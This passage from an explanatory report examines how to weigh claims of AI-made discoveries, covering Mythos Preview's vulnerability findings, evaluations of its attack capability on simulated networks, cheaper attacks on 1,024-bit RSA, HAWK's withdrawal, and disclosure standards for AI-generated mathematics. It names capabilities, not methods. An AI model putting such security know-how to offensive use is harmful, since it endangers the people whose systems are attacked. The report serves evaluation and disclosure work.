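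Anthropic's contractors received the most serious findings first, so their 198 reports were probably not a random sample of everything the model found, though they may be a fair guide to the other critical findings. A company could estimate what share of all its findings are valid, at little expense, by numbering them, letting an outsider draw 100 numbers at random, and publishing the verdict on each. If the findings fall into different kinds, such as memory errors and logic flaws, the outsider should draw a separate sample from each kind.

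### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Two months after the announcement, the research organization Epoch AI collected the public evidence about Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI reached different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit known flaws and its ability to find new ones.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored two to three months ahead.

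Skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found an innocent explanation for part of the disagreement. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, and some tests were too easy to reveal a difference between the two models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute independently reached a similar view. Its evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up from earlier ones. In one simulated network, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. But as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes, the institute's tests did not show that the model could reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

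The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organizations, the number of newly registered serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but Project Glasswing also offered up to $100 million of free use. People who search far more will find more flaws even if their tools are no better.

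The startup AISLE says that even small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This is some evidence that earlier tools were already good, although recognizing a published flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

Curl provided a harder test, because several AI tools had already scanned it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found problems any better than earlier tools had. The low yield was not simply a sign that curl had few flaws left to find. Curl had 18 vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-June and 22 in early October, though new code may account for some of these, and many people were searching for them.

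Organizations in Project Glasswing were more enthusiastic. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model had not found entirely new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud division said it was better than previous models. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported completing a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but its praise covered several companies' models, so it does little to set Mythos Preview apart.

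Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws is unclear, and that the model's advantage probably lies in fewer false positives and better judgments of severity. That could still be a large practical benefit. Curl's maintainers had more reports than they had time to review, and a tool that wastes less of their time may do more for security than one that finds slightly more flaws. To measure the gain in finding flaws, someone would have to give two models the same code and budget, then ask maintainers to judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

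### Claims with the details withheld

While most of its findings awaited a fix, Anthropic withheld the details and published 15 *cryptographic commitments* instead. A commitment works like this:

1. The company writes a document, such as a report of a flaw.
2. It puts the document through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string, and publishes the string.
3. Once a fix is available, it publishes the document.
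4. Anyone can put the document through the same function and check that the string matches.

Nobody can feasibly work out an unknown report from the string, or find a second document that produces the same string. A match therefore proves that the company had this exact document when it published the string and has not changed it since.

A commitment proves nothing about a document's contents until the company publishes the document. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Even a matching document does not by itself establish that the flaw is real, that nobody else knew of it, or that the model found it without help, so readers still have to ask the five questions about it. Fifteen documents are also too few to confirm a claim about thousands of flaws.

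On the day a commitment is published, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a company with no findings could publish 15 strings just as easily. The commitment is valuable because Anthropic also promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. For any flaw reported by April 7, that period ended no later than August 20, 2026. A missing or worthless document after the deadline would count heavily against the company.

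The curl project handled a withheld flaw more simply. In early October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that one of the 22 was of high severity, only the third since 2021. Curl rates severity on its own four-level scale because its maintainers don't trust the numerical scores common in the industry. Stenberg gave the flaw's register number and said the fix and all the details would appear on October 14, but he revealed nothing about how it worked.

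Readers had good reason to believe the maintainer at once. A maintainer gains little by advertising a serious flaw in his own program, and anyone who doubted the announcement had to wait only about a week for the details. A claim deserves more caution when its details are withheld and no date is set for releasing them.

### A weakness in old RSA keys

Checking an encryption claim also requires distinguishing a weakness in an outdated system from a break of the encryption people use now. RSA, for example, is a method for encrypting data and signing documents, and its security depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number. The size of that number in bits determines the strength of the key. Keys of 1,024 bits are obsolete, and 2,048-bit keys are common today.

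In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had made 1,024-bit RSA cheaper to attack in two ways. Kovacs (2026) reported the result accurately in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* and added that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

One of the two papers is about forged signatures. In *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, Antipov (2026) reports that two agents repeated an experiment that another group had published in September. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and forged one signature using 391 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). The earlier group had needed 1,380 core-years, about 3.5 times as much. The agents' calculation took 3.2 days, while the earlier group's took five months.

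The five questions help to put this result in proportion:

- The weakness exists, as the September experiment had already shown.
- Whether an attacker could reach it depends on how a particular system uses RSA, and many systems do not meet the conditions.
- The agents forged a signature for a test problem on a software imitation of a signing device, and the paper reports no attack on a system in use.
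- The severity is limited because the recommendations of NIST, the US standards agency, have long ruled out new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, although they still allow people to check old ones.
- The weakness was not new. Schneier (2026) traces the idea behind the September attack to 2007, and most of DeepMind's gain came from better code and organization.

Forging one signature also achieves much less than breaking the key, because it does not reveal the key owner's secret number. Factoring the same key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years.

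The other paper is about factoring many keys at once, and it proposes sharing part of the work among them. The preparation costs about as much as breaking one key, and each key after that costs about a thirtieth as much as before. If breaking one key in the ordinary way costs 1 unit, the cost of breaking n keys is

1 + n/30

For a single key, this is 1.03 units, so the method saves nothing. For 30 keys, it is 2 units instead of 30, a 15-fold reduction. The reduction approaches 30-fold only for a very large number of keys. These figures come from a mathematical model, and the researchers have not yet implemented the method.

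None of this means that 2,048-bit RSA is close to being broken. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that factoring such a key is about 100 billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers. Even if a 3.5-fold saving applied in full, it would still be nearly 30 billion times beyond their reach.

The announcement still matters even though the keys are old. The same paper estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key today would take about $30 million of computing. A government could afford that, and old equipment can stay in service for many years. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) adds that the September technique lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. An accurate summary is that attacks on an obsolete key size became cheaper, and anyone who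 still depends on it has another reason to replace it.

#### The withdrawal of HAWK

A result from July 2026 did more damage to its target, which nobody was using yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a weakness that Mythos Preview found in HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist future quantum computers. The weakness roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. This is about the strongest confirmation possible, because they had the most to lose by agreeing.

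Anthropic announced a second result the same day, an improved attack that works only on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how large the safety margin is. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), considered the two results very different in quality. He also warned that an apparent new result from a model may not be real, and said that he had been receiving surprising "results" from an unreleased model.

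### Encryption findings that name no algorithm

A claimed vulnerability is hardest to judge when its finders withhold both the method and the target. On December 2, 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had told them of findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat (Stone, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that unreleased models from each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption (Associated Press, *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, 2026).

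The models probably found something real, since two competing companies reported it and the agencies took it seriously enough to warn the public. But the agencies learned of the findings from the companies, so they count as a separate source only to the extent that their own experts checked the work. The statements also don't show how large the weaknesses are. A weakness that cut the time for an attack from a trillion years to a billion would fit the published wording without putting anyone's messages at risk.

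Outside experts can help check a claimed vulnerability without revealing it to attackers. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers that assesses claimed breaks. By December 1 it had published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography, the family of methods that includes HAWK. Readers must still take such a panel's word, but its members have seen the details and do not all work for the company that made the claim.

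After the agencies' warning, people on social media claimed that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Their posts are almost no evidence that it had, because RSA is the best-known encryption method and people would probably have started the same rumor whichever algorithm the agencies had in mind.

A laboratory that could factor 2,048-bit keys could prove it without revealing the method. Cryptographers released a 2,048-bit challenge number long ago, and nobody has published its factors. If the laboratory announced them, anyone could check them within minutes.

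## Deciding when the evidence is enough

How probable a claim must be before someone acts on it depends on the action and what that person stands to gain and lose. Someone who thinks a reported software flaw has only a 10% chance of being real may still be wise to take an easy precaution tonight. But spending a year building on a new theorem may be unwise for a mathematician who gives it a 75% chance of being correct.

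### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Suppose that acting on it gains B if it is true and costs C if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. The average result of acting is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when pB + pC is greater than C, so the rule is to act when

p > C / (B + C)

In odds form, the posterior odds have to exceed C/B. The same rule applies to an announcer deciding whether to publish, but the gains and losses are different. This is one reason an announcer can be ready to publish before a reader should rely on the result.

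A small company that hears of a flaw in a program it uses may be able to protect itself by switching off a minor feature. If this causes 1 unit of trouble when the report is false and saves 50 when it is true, the threshold for acting is a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, that the report is true. In the spring of 2026, about 15% of the reports that the curl project received were real vulnerabilities. At that rate, a company that acted on 100 unchecked reports would waste 85 units and save 750.

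The mathematician gains three months by starting at once instead of waiting for confirmation if the theorem is true, but loses a year's work if it is false. The threshold is therefore 12/15, or 80%. The mathematician can lower it by starting with the parts of the project that would be useful anyway. If that cuts the possible loss from twelve months to two, the threshold falls to 2/5, or 40%. Number theorists did something similar for decades when they published theorems that began "assuming the Riemann hypothesis".

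The figures for B, C and p are usually guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risks from AI, defends using rough probabilities with the example of the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against its launch in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on. But the paper argues that doing nothing is also a choice, and that people who have to choose must work with the estimates they have.

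The rule seems open to abuse, because anyone can lower the threshold by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this is a problem only when the probability really is tiny. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) answers a similar worry, that we should be afraid to drop a pencil in case it destroys the world. Because there is no plausible way for this to happen, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. When someone reports a flaw, it also helps to get the estimate of B from someone else and to count the harm that the precaution itself could do.

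### What another check is worth

A further check is worth doing only if some result of it would change the decision. Suppose the mathematician can check the proof with a method that passes every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones. The table compares the average result with and without the check, using the same invented gain of three months and loss of twelve.

| Probability before the check | Decision without it | Probability after a pass | Most the check is worth |
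|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Don't build | 69% | Nothing |
| 50% | Don't build | 95% | 1.2 months |
| 80% | Either | 98.8% | 2.3 months |
| 95% | Build | 99.7% | 0.6 months |
| 99% | Build | 99.95% | 0.1 months |

The check is most valuable at the threshold, where the mathematician is undecided. In the first row, a pass would raise the probability from 10% to 69%, which is still below the 80% threshold, so the check is worth running only as the first of two. In the last row, the mathematician should spend no more than about three days on the check.

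Waiting for a check can also lose more than the check saves. Suppose the company gives the reported flaw a 10% chance of being real. A perfect check would spare it a needless precaution nine times in ten, which is worth 0.9 units. Suppose also that, if the flaw is real, each day without protection brings 5% of the harm, or 2.5 units. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.25 units a day, which after four days exceeds what the check could save. The company should switch the feature off first and investigate afterwards.

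A failed attempt to reproduce the flaw may not change the decision either. If attempts to reproduce a real flaw fail 30% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that this flaw is real from 10% to about 3%, still above the 2% threshold. The result could affect a decision about a more drastic step, such as taking the whole service offline.

Waiting is right when the action is hard to reverse and somebody else is about to finish a good check. Anyone who wanted to build on Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to wait only a day for the Lean and Mathlib communities to check it. A chemist interested in one of A-Lab's compounds had much less reason to wait, since the correction to the paper came more than two years after the announcement. Following the recipe and measuring the product would have been quicker. Waiting can also fail if everyone leaves the check to somebody else.

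### How confident a reader can be

However many checks a claim passes, the reader's calculation may itself contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues studied this problem for estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe X is really giving its probability on the assumption that the expert's argument, A, is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

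In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of a catastrophe that the report missed, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

Suppose a reader combines the results of several checks and calculates a one-in-a-million chance that a discovery claim is false. The calculation itself could be badly wrong, perhaps because the checks share a fault. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance of that, and a 10% chance that the claim is false in that case, the overall chance that the claim is false is about one in 10,000. More checks of the same kind would reduce only the one-in-a-million figure.

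The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. Calculation errors are also common. Hospitals get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

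Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One influential paper put the risk of a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory turning the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a gap in the reasoning. The argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the result if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

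*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support such a number. That doesn't make the collider dangerous, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

#### What makes a hidden flaw less likely

Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation, testing the theory's predictions about more common events, and assigning a "red" team to argue against the team that made the estimate. The best protection is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Their example is a 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. It argued that such black holes would evaporate at once, that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, which would prevent the dangerous behavior,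 and that any still able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. The evidence from the stars would still hold if the theory of evaporation were wrong.

Conservative estimates don't offer this protection. An analyst who assumes the worst value for every number in a model allows for errors in the numbers, but not for an error in the model itself. Similarly, if a laboratory's AI reviewer checks for the wrong things, setting a stricter pass mark doesn't correct that.

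Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into flaws of theory, model and calculation. A Lean proof makes calculation errors very unlikely, but a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended theorem is more like a model that doesn't fit the world.

This limit seldom affects ordinary decisions. A mathematician with a threshold of 80% has no reason to care whether the chance of error is one in a million or one in 1,000. The limit matters when C is enormous. If a mistake would do 100,000 times as much harm as a success would do good, the threshold is 99.999%, and a claim with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false falls short.

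### Believing too early and dismissing too long

Believing a false claim wastes the time of everyone who builds on it. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew the three papers affected by its October sign error within a day. If the error had stayed hidden for a year, other people's papers would have depended on it too.

Governments that believe every announcement can also make bad policy. They might, for example, assign work to AI systems that can't yet do it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, warns that companies use particular mathematical tasks as misleading measures of how well their products reason in general. It advises governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

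The opposite mistake attracts less attention because nobody has to publish a correction. After the false announcement about ten Erdős problems in October 2025, Olson called the episode the latest sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier." The announcement was misleading, as Olson said, but a vice president's misreading of a website was very weak evidence about how good the models would become. Within 14 months, AI systems had helped settle the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

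OpenAI began training a new model on August 28, 2026, and by September 21 it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the pace surprised even the company's own mathematicians. OpenAI approached several outside mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent one, AGMAI, instead. Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The group surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on September 29. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later.

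Mathematicians had barely finished writing rules for mass releases of AI-generated proofs when one arrived. Three weeks after the release, Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, was still urging journals to start requiring detailed disclosure of AI use. The rules could have been ready if work on them had started earlier, though this would not have increased the number of referees. The Leiden Declaration had advised mathematical societies in June to prepare for major results "claimed using unconventional means."

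Preparing for a development requires much less evidence than believing it will happen. Suppose that drafting a disclosure policy takes a journal 1 unit of effort and saves it 20 if AI-generated papers start to arrive in bulk. The journal should draft the policy as soon as it thinks the chance of that is above 5%. An editor in late 2025 could have rejected the claim about the ten Erdős problems, doubted the next few announcements, and still started on the policy.

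### Rationing expert time

When claims arrive by the hundred, a worthwhile check may not happen because the experts are busy. Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours to read one manuscript carefully. Reading the October release would then take about 28,900 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, reading one manuscript would cost $4,000.

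A sensible way to ration expert time is to rank claims by how much each hour of checking would improve people's decisions. If two lemmas each take 40 hours to read, the one that 20 researchers want to use deserves priority over the one that two want to use. A famous theorem with a complete Lean proof may need less expert time than an obscure theorem without one, because Lean checks the proof and the statement can be quick to read.

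How useful a result is matters as well as how doubtful it is. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the company Math, Inc. used AI to write a Lean proof of a sphere-packing result that a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. The theorem was not seriously in doubt, and the team eventually decided that throwing the code away was less trouble than cleaning it up.

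Several proposals would reduce the work that reaches experts. Rute (2025) wants the Lean community to publish clear instructions for anyone who claims a theorem. He also favors challenge files that use only Mathlib's definitions, so that a checker has a clear target. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* suggests requiring outside review of some AI-assisted papers before submission. It also asks authors to give referees exact references and, where feasible, formal proofs.

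Sorting the results also helps. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) selects 103 groups of results from the October release in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related subjects, and marks those with a Lean proof, so a specialist can find the relevant papers in a few minutes. It also repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", which suggests that the results without a Lean proof need the closest reading.

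Some mathematicians would rather not check the results. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power", pointed out that mathematicians had not asked for it, and urged them to stop working with OpenAI. The complaint about unpaid work is fair, but refusing to check would leave the errors in place, and people outside mathematics would go on citing the results.

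In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asks laboratories to search the literature and produce readable proofs before releasing results, and then to fund the work of understanding the results. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs, but did not specify in its October announcement who would choose them. A company that picks which results receive attention could steer experts towards its best ones.

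### What an announcer should publish

Readers can do most of the calculations in this report only if the announcer supplies the inputs. Five items would cover the main ones:

- **The denominator:** how many problems the system tried, how many attempts it made at each, and how people chose the problems.
- **Human help:** the prompts, and who selected, steered or repaired the outputs.
- **Checks done:** who or what carried out each check, and which parts of the result it covered.
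- **Known gaps:** unproved assumptions, unread sections, and differences between the paper and any formal version.
- **A corrections log:** each error with its date and cause, and the other results that depended on it.

AGMAI's recommendations cover nearly all of this. They appeared a week before OpenAI's October release, and OpenAI says it drew on them, so the release is a good test of how far a company will go in following them.

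| Item | What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI published in October |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | The number of comparable problems tried without success, and how the laboratory chose them | A total of about 4,000 problems |
| Human help | The prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the cost for every result | Prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average for computing |
| Checks done | A formal proof wherever possible, with a challenge file | Lean proofs for about 42% |
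| Known gaps | The formalization status of each paper | A general warning about results without a Lean proof |
| Corrections log | A scholarly repository outside the laboratory's control that records changes | A log in OpenAI's own repository |

The clearest improvement is that OpenAI reported in October how many problems were attempted, whereas in August it had given no count of failures. The figure of 4,000 appeared directly under the headline of The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, which is about 234, or 6% of those attempted. They compare the overall rate of 9% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model is very unlikely to have become five times worse, so the later problems were probably harder, and a reader can't interpret either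 rate without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems.

Disclosure of human help was weaker. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Outsiders have the prompts for only ten results, so they can't tell which of the others were produced this way. The company had been similarly vague in February. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* describes the supervision of its First Proof attempts as limited, with researchers sometimes prompting the model. A useful disclosure can be short. Kretschmer's essay begins by naming the model he used and four tasks it did, such as checking facts and finding words he could not recall, and states that he wrote all the text himself.

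Anthropic's record is mixed in a different way. According to Willison, it disclosed spending $100,000 on tokens for its July cryptography results and quoted from its prompts, including one that told the model not to look for "low hanging fruit". Avigad and colleagues single out Anthropic's August report on the zeros of the zeta function and OpenAI's report on the unit distance conjecture as work done well, because both contributed to understanding and other mathematicians built on them. But by AGMAI's standards, Anthropic should have supplied a readable version of the November proof instead of leaving outsiders to write the first guide.

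AGMAI also asked the laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Neither company has agreed. OpenAI argues that it has to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists, and says it is working to release the model behind the October results. Access would help readers as well as researchers, since outsiders could then measure the model's success rate on problems they choose.

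OpenAI's corrections log is worth copying. In the entry for the three withdrawn manuscripts, OpenAI gave the cause and identified the two papers that depended on the faulty construction, so readers could tell which results to stop using. Leech and colleagues consider the repairs to other manuscripts normal for mathematics at this level. AGMAI's request for a repository outside the company's control is still reasonable, because people who announce a result can delete their own record of it, as OpenAI's researchers did with most of their posts about the ten Erdős problems.
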